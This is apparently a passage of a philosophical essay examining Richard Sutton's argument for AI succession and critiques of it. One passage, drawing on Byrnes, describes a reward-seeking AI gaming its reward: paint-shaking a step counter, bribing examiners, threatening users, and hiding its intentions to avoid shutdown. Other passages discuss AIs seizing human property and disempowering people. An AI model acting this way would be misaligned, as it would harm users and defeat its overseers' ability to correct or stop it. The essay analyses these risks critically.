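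This doesn't prove there would be a fight. The best case for optimism, given in a contribution to the discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, is that many social scientists think well-informed, rational parties who can negotiate usually lose more and risk more by fighting than by trading. In the second row of the example, people could offer the AI 50 on top of its 30 from trade. It would then get 80 without fighting, and they would keep 50 instead of facing a 90% chance of losing everything. By the third row, however, people would have to give up 93 to keep the peace, leaving them with 7.

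Bargaining can therefore prevent a war while people still lose nearly everything. If the economy had grown enormously, 7% of it might provide a very comfortable life. But people would also need the AI to keep the agreement, and one made at the early stage would give it no selfish reason to do so at the last stage.

Sutton's answer to this, which he gave in Singapore, is that people should change the world AIs live in instead of changing the AIs, because people who grow up where cooperation isn't rational don't cooperate. In the example, this would mean deterring seizure, as courts and police deter theft. That is a sensible aim, but the institutions would have to keep deterring agents more intelligent than the people running them. Byrnes also warns against assuming that an agent which cooperates in the 95% of situations where cooperating benefits it will do so in the other 5%, because a selfish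 agent would learn to tell the two apart.

Other AIs might do the enforcing, especially if there were many of them with different goals, as Sutton hopes. They would all benefit from secure property and reliable contracts, but they could protect one another's property without protecting anyone else's. European settlers could rely on contracts among themselves while taking Native American land.

Byrnes wants an AI that treats people well even when it could get away with doing otherwise. He observes that working adults could kill their pets and their frail, retired parents and take their things, but don't, because they like having them around. Byrnes thinks Sutton overlooks the possibility of such an AI because Sutton seems to see only two choices: building superintelligence as fast as possible, or preventing it forever through a worldwide dictatorship. Byrnes considers Sutton mistaken but not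 "omnicidal", because Sutton could accept a risk of extinction without wishing for it if he sees only those two choices.

### Does intelligence bring good values?

Most of these dangers would disappear if greater intelligence reliably brought good values. According to Price, Sutton once asked on social media why AIs that became smarter than people, and so could be more powerful, shouldn't be more powerful. Price thinks that people with such views are reviving the maxim that might makes right. This is unfair to Sutton's case as a whole, since he argues against domination when he discusses slavery and cooperation. But the answer to his question obviously depends on what the AIs would do with the power.

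Sutton's definition of intelligence doesn't support his moral case, because a being can be very good at achieving goals whatever its goals are. AI safety researchers make a more general claim, called the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

Byrnes argues that knowing what other people want doesn't by itself make someone want to help them. He gives the example of a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. Someone watching learns that the queue leads to ice cream and that Ahmed wants some, but will join only if they already like ice cream. Similarly, a hunter may understand an animal's mind very well and use that understanding to kill it.

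Byrnes finds the same problem in Silver and Sutton's proposed reward scheme. An AI whose reward depended on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps could increase its reward by forcing the user to exercise endlessly, or by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. If the user wanted to learn Spanish and the reward depended on an exam, the AI could bribe the examiner. User feedback would not necessarily fix this, because the AI could threaten the user into giving good feedback. Programmers can currently switch off a misbehaving agent and adjust its reward, but Byrnes expects that a sufficiently good planner would foresee this and hide its intentions. In his account, a more intelligent agent makes the problem worse because it finds more ways to get the reward.

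Byrnes is much less worried about whether language models will be kind, because he thinks they mostly inherit kindness from the people whose writing they learn from. He makes an exception for the effects of reinforcement learning added afterwards. If Byrnes is right, the AI Sutton is trying to build is more dangerous than the language models Sutton regards as a dead end.

The forecast is open to doubt. One reader of his essay suggested that training by reward might instead produce a collection of habits and aversions, as it seems to have done in people. A mathematician, for example, would probably refuse a drug that gave the rewarding feeling of having solved a famous problem. Byrnes replied to a similar example, of a revolutionary who dies under torture without giving up a secret, that the wish for other people's admiration is itself one of the brain's rewards. This explains the human case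 reasonably well, but it doesn't settle what habits a very different agent would acquire.

Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, might restore the link between intelligence and goodness. In another comment under Byrnes's essay, a reader points out that if moral realism is correct, an AI's original instincts matter less than its ability to discover moral truths and be motivated by them. But a superintelligence might be excellent at discovering these truths without being motivated by them, just as a person can know that cruelty is wrong and not care. Sutton also cannot easily rely on moral realism, because he responded to Patel's proposal to teach AIs good values by asking whether any values were universal.

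Some people who welcome AI successors don't believe that intelligence makes anyone moral. In a debate with Shapira, a successionist called Lumpenspace firmly said no when asked whether "the arc of intelligence bends toward morality". The two still disagreed about the orthogonality thesis, because Lumpenspace thought a superintelligence would find it boring to fill the world with paperclips, the standard example of a pointless goal. Even if this is right, the superintelligence might not find people interesting enough to keep.

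Another question is whether the successors would have lives worth living. Byrnes notes that cooperation does not require friendship or compassion, because agents can calculate what they stand to gain or lose by cooperating, including the effects on their reputation. He thinks that he and almost everyone else would regard a future universe without such feelings as a bad one. On this view, the future could be bad even if Sutton is right about cooperation.

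Other defenders of replacement base their case on AI wellbeing. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) attacks utilitarians at AI companies who imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. These utilitarians want to maximize total wellbeing, whoever has it. Sutton does not argue from total wellbeing, and his points about slavery, parenthood and control would apply even if AIs were no happier than people.

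One advantage of the utilitarian argument is that it sets a standard successors could fail to meet. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, an online discussion of Hendrycks's essay, one commenter says that anyone who wants a flourishing AI still has to solve alignment, because a misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals instead of anyone's wellbeing. Another replies that an AI told to maximise its own wellbeing might do so very well and wipe out humanity in the process.

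Faggella also told Price that humans will not be the permanent centre of moral value, but that he wants whatever follows them to be worthy of the role, in a remark Landymore quotes in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Sutton asks that AIs cooperate and hopes that people will accept the change voluntarily. An AI could meet both conditions without having any experiences.

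## Whether the cosmic story is naturalistic ethics or a kind of faith

Sutton's arguments about slavery and control concern how capable minds should treat one another, and they would apply anywhere and at any time. He draws another reason for welcoming succession from the history of the universe. In the interview with Patel, he first gave a human reason, that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves and are now succeeding. He then called this "human-centric" and proposed taking "the point of view of the universe" instead.

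### The four stages and the age of design

From that point of view, he said, the universe has had a stage of dust, a stage of stars and planets, and a stage of life. It is now entering a fourth, in which living things give rise to designed ones. An earlier version of the scheme is a table of milestones on his 2015 slides. These are the entries Sutton dated, followed by the two he expected next:

| Years ago | Milestone |
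|---|---|
| 14 billion | Big Bang |
| 4.5 billion | Formation of the Earth and solar system |
| 3.7 billion | First replicators, and so the origin of life |
| 1.1 billion | Sexual reproduction |
| 1 million | Humans |
| 100,000 | Language |
| 10,000 | Agriculture and metal tools |
| 5,000 | Writing |
| 200 | Industrial revolution |
| 70 | Computers |
| ? | Artificial intelligence, then superintelligence |

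A replicator makes copies of itself without needing to understand how it works. Parents produce intelligent children in this way, although nobody yet knows how intelligence works. Sutton told Patel that designers understand what they build, so they can change it in different ways and at different speeds. He thinks that once AIs can design other AIs, new minds might come entirely from design and construction.

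Sutton's own technical advice blurs this contrast. Elsewhere in the 2015 slides, he distinguished design, in which engineers build in their ideas about how minds work, from "meta-design", in which they choose only general principles and algorithms and leave the rest to computation and data. He thought meta-design had worked better in the long run. People who built a mind that way would understand how it learns but not necessarily what it had learned, and parents are in a similar position.

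Replication might not end, because software is easier to copy than any organism. Sutton warned Patel that a digital mind that absorbs what another has learned might also absorb viruses or hidden goals. Absorbing them would fit his description of replication as copying without understanding.

Sutton has drawn slightly different conclusions from the story at different times. In June 2025 he said in Singapore that AI "is the inevitable next step in the development of the universe" and would be an "unalloyed good", according to NUS News. Three months later he told Patel that people should be proud of bringing about "this great transition in the universe", but also that some possible outcomes were bad. In the 2026 abstract, he wrote more guardedly that AI "can be viewed as" the next step.

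Sutton's cosmic story doesn't require a god, a soul or a plan. It looks like an attempt at naturalistic ethics, which explains value by natural facts alone. Evidence can correct the story's factual claims, and astronomers would already amend the first stage, since the earliest stars formed from gas and most dust came later, from stars. The general idea that the universe and its parts constantly evolve is also respectable. According to the introduction to a volume in NASA's history series, this idea, called cosmic evolution, became widely accepted only during the Space Age. The same volume has a chapter on a "postbiological universe".

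The scientific work closest to Sutton's scheme is probably *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. They traced a handful of changes in how living things store and pass on information, from the first replicating molecules to human language. A shift from inheritance to design could be another such change. But in many of their transitions, things that had reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, as the cells of an animal do. Machines replacing humans would not fit that pattern, though humans merging with machines might. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also saw no theoretical reason to expect living things to become more complex over time, so their work doesn't support the claim that succession is inevitable.

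Even if Sutton has the order right, the later stages did not replace the earlier ones. Stars kept shining after planets formed, and bacteria still thrive billions of years after more complex cells appeared.

The stages also depend on who chooses them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil counts six epochs, the last of which is the universe waking up, according to a summary posted by the Lifeboat Foundation. Sutton's table leaves out photosynthesis and the mass extinctions, and it gets more crowded towards the present because he picked events that led to people and computers. A list of events that led to beetles could be just as accurate.

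### From "next" to "good"

To get from the story to his advice, Sutton needs a premise that he doesn't state:

1. AI is the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe.
2. People should embrace the next big step in the development of the universe, whatever it is.
3. Therefore, people should embrace AI.

The second line is missing from Sutton's argument. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap, meaning that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is alone. The gap doesn't make Sutton's conclusion false, but he has to add a value judgment to reach it.

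Taken literally, the second line is very hard to believe. In about five billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant and end any life left on Earth. This will be a big and inevitable step in the development of the solar system, but nobody thinks that makes it good.

G. E. Moore examined a similar argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903), when many writers thought people ought to follow the direction of evolution. His main example was the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who often treated "more evolved" as equivalent to "higher". Moore replied that evolution shows only which creatures survive. He observed that the Europeans' survival, which they took as proof of their superiority to Native Americans, showed only that they could kill Native Americans more easily than Native Americans could kill them.

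Moore thought that being more evolved could at most be a sign of being better, and only if someone proved that the two generally go together, judged by an independent standard such as pleasure. Sutton would need a similar proof for his stages, but he has very little evidence for one. As far as anyone knows, there was nobody to be well or badly off before life began. Life then brought both pleasure and suffering, so he has only one stage from which to predict the value of the next.

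The biologist T. H. Huxley, a combative defender of Darwin, went further in "Evolution and Ethics", a lecture he gave at Oxford in May 1893. He called the struggle for existence the "cosmic process" and argued that society makes ethical progress by combating it, not by imitating it or running away from it. He also pointed out that the fittest organisms need not be the most advanced. If an ice age returned, he said in a passage quoted in The Spectator's *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces* (1893), the fittest plants might be "more and more stunted and humbler and humbler organisms".

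Sutton could answer that Huxley was attacking natural selection, which the age of design would leave behind. That reply is fair, but the more fully people understand and control what they build, the more responsible they are for how it turns out. If AI is a product of design, its makers can ask whether a particular design is good, and they can't answer that question by saying that the universe was due for a new stage.

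Leslie Stephen objected to Huxley in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893) that if human ethics has to struggle against a cosmic nature that is millions of years old, "the microcosm may get the worst of it." Sutton similarly warns that people have little control over the long-term future. But Stephen's objection is about who would win, and a cause can be good even if it is hopeless. Huxley also contrasts people with the cosmos too sharply, since people are part of nature. This doesn't help Sutton, though, because if building AI is something the universe does through people, then so is regulating it or refusing to build it.

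None of these objections rules out naturalistic ethics. Nuccetelli notes in *Moral Knowledge* that evolutionary theorists now seem able to claim that they don't define moral terms by natural ones or infer what people ought to do from the course of evolution. A naturalist might hold, for example, that wellbeing is what matters, and then investigate whether AI would increase it. But the case for succession would then depend on AI's effect on wellbeing, and AI's place in a sequence of stages would add no support.

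Others who tell similar stories do name a value. Daniel Faggella told a symposium in New York in September 2025 that the capacity for experience may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. According to Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked whether people should let AI carry it further if it could. In the podcast episode *Martin Rees*, Faggella describes the British cosmologist's belief that humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligence. The episode's subtitle includes the condition "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

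These premises specify what a successor would have to be like, though they can be disputed. Sutton comes closest to offering such a premise when he praises the effort to understand intelligence. But that gives people a reason to study minds, not to hand over power to them, and he had already set that reason aside as human-centric. His research programme also includes the conviction that more far-sighted and complex intelligence will be good for the world. If true, that would be a reason to hand over power, but it is the claim his critics deny.

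The point of view of the universe doesn't fill the gap either. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick used that phrase in the nineteenth century to say that one individual's good matters no more than another's. Under his principle, it would be just as wrong to ignore people as to ignore AIs that can be well or badly off.

### The marks of a faith

Without a stated premise, Sutton's confidence can look like faith. In *Evolution as a Religion* (1985), the philosopher Mary Midgley argued that some scientists had turned evolution into a story that told people what their lives were for. She criticised the "escalator fallacy", the belief that evolution carries life steadily upwards to humans and then to something greater. Darwin's theory describes a branching bush with no top. Midgley thought a religion could do without a god, and that faith had more to do with feeling part of a larger whole, whose aims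 give meaning to one's own and may justify sacrifice.

The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci applied a related idea to robotics in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that popular books by Kurzweil and Hans Moravec shared a pattern with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Like the ancient writers, Kurzweil and Moravec were dissatisfied with bodily life and expected a new world in which minds would live on in better bodies, but they relied on evolution rather than God to bring it about. In a later article, Geraci and Robinson write that people who advocate a transcendent future of cyborgs and immortal uploaded minds "have engaged in religious work".

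Moravec, whom Sutton quotes and whose charts he uses, fits this description well. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* compares Sutton's advice not to resist with a passage from Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) in which human genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing their replacements. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) quotes Moravec calling future machines "mind children" built "in our image and likeness", a phrase that echoes God's creation of humans in Genesis.

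Midgley and Geraci between them suggest four things to look for: a direction in history, an end that gives humanity a role, comfort for what people will lose, and a call to accept what is coming.

Sutton's history has a direction, but it isn't teleology in the strict sense, because he doesn't explain it by an end towards which the universe is moving. He expects AI for ordinary reasons, such as the money to be made from it. His story has no final state either, as the 2015 table continues after superintelligence with three dots. In 2015 he allowed that the story might fail if humanity destroyed itself first. By 2025 he was using "inevitable" without that exception, which makes the later version more like a prophecy.

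Humanity's role in the story is to be the replicators who bring about the age of design, and Sutton thinks people should be proud of this. He also offers comfort. Rifat reports that Sutton said in Toronto that humans were not the final form of being, and called for people to celebrate AI's achievements as symbolic extensions of their civilisation's progress. His call for acceptance is the clearest of all, since he tells people to lose their sense of entitlement and not to resist.

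Sutton therefore shows three of the four marks plainly and the first in part. But the test is loose, because a patriot may also believe that their country is making progress, that they have a part in it, and that it will outlive them. Sutton's case for succession includes no worship and no promise that anyone now alive will be saved. People can also believe succession is inevitable without finding comfort in it. The AI employee who told Teslo that superintelligence could not be stopped sounded resigned rather than proud.

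Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, fits the description much better, and he accepts it. According to Vox, he calls e/acc a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. He bases this faith on physics. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, Verdon says that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more free energy, which is energy available to do work, and turn it into entropy. He concludes that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter does more of this, and he makes it a goal of e/acc to speed up the process.

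Verdon's argument has the same gap as Sutton's, but it is easier to see. A physical law can make an outcome probable without making it good. A forest fire, for example, turns free energy into entropy very quickly, but that doesn't make the fire good. If physical law favours the outcome so strongly, it's also unclear why anyone needs to help bring it about. Sutton relies on no such law and has not called his view any kind of religion.

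Sutton's remarks to Patel fit neither naturalistic ethics nor faith well, since he called pride or horror at AIs "our choice" and doubted that any values were universal. If pride is a choice, the facts of cosmic history don't require it, so the story can't be naturalistic ethics of the kind Moore attacked. Believers in a faith would usually say that people who felt horror were wrong, and Sutton didn't. His doubt about universal values also creates a problem for his claim that AI will be an unalloyed good, because he would have to say by whose values.

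Perhaps the best interpretation is that Sutton is offering an attitude. AI "can be viewed as" the next step, and people who view it that way may find the change less frightening. This is coherent, and it may well be kind advice for someone worried about a future they can't affect. But it gives people who prefer a different attitude no reason to adopt this one, especially if they still hope to affect the future.

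### Why the story appeals

Kulveit thinks successionist beliefs spread because they relieve a painful tension. Most people who work on advanced AI know the basic arguments that it could be catastrophic, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Even without a catastrophe, it is sad to imagine machines making human work and achievement irrelevant. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir removes much of this discomfort, because it lets the builders see themselves as heroes on the right side of history and the future as good. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people close to the work and to grow as powerful AI approaches.

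At drinks after the New York symposium, Samuel met a researcher at a major AI company who fits this account. He cheerfully told her that he was "okay with" human extinction "on the cosmic level," because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

It is less clear that the account fits Sutton. He builds AI, and Kulveit quotes him on treating AIs as children, but he was already telling his cosmic story in 2015, well before the present race. He also thinks the fear of AI is exaggerated, so he may feel little tension to relieve. The explanation becomes very hard to test if both fear and calm count as evidence for it, with calm read as a way of relieving the tension.

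A commenter on Kulveit's essay objected that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that one could write much the same essay about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about beliefs in AI doom. The commenter is right that explaining where a belief came from doesn't show it to be false, but Kulveit doesn't argue that it does. He says at the start that he is explaining why the ideas spread, whether or not they are true, and he puts his arguments against them in an appendix.

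One of those arguments applies closely to Sutton. Kulveit says successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession may happen and even be desirable, then treat it as support for the much stronger claim that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. The four stages could at best support the modest claim. The psychological account has a more limited use, which is to show that people's confidence in a belief is weaker evidence for it when the belief is convenient for them. This matters when listeners are inclined to trust Sutton about the universe because he was right about reinforcement learning.

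### Value to someone

Samuel argues that there is no cosmic standpoint that determines value, because value is "always value to someone", and "we're valuable to us". She recalls a Jewish teaching that everyone should carry two slips of paper, one reading "I am but dust and ashes" and the other "The world was created for me". She thinks people who would accept replacement by a more valuable species have forgotten the second slip.

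If she is right, people can defend their own future without proving that the universe is better off with them in it, just as parents can feed their children without proving that this is the best possible use of the food. People who want their grandchildren to have a say in the world already have a reason to oppose an AI that would take that say away, and Sutton's stages don't remove that reason.

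Samuel's criticism leaves room for humanity to change. She agrees with the successionists that people will not look the same in a thousand or a million years, and she says that classical humanism has no good answer to the question of which changes to accept. She calls this a spiritual question that demands a spiritual response, but she disagrees with the answer the successionists give.

AIs might become "someone" too, which is a difficulty for her view. A world run by AIs could then be valuable to them, and they could defend their future on the same grounds. An AI company could also say that it is only pursuing what it values. The company's claim is easier to answer, because its project would affect billions of people who have an equal right to care about what happens to them. The AIs' claim would be harder to dismiss, but until such AIs exist, there are none to wrong, and people are still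 free to decide whether to create AIs with a rival claim to the future.
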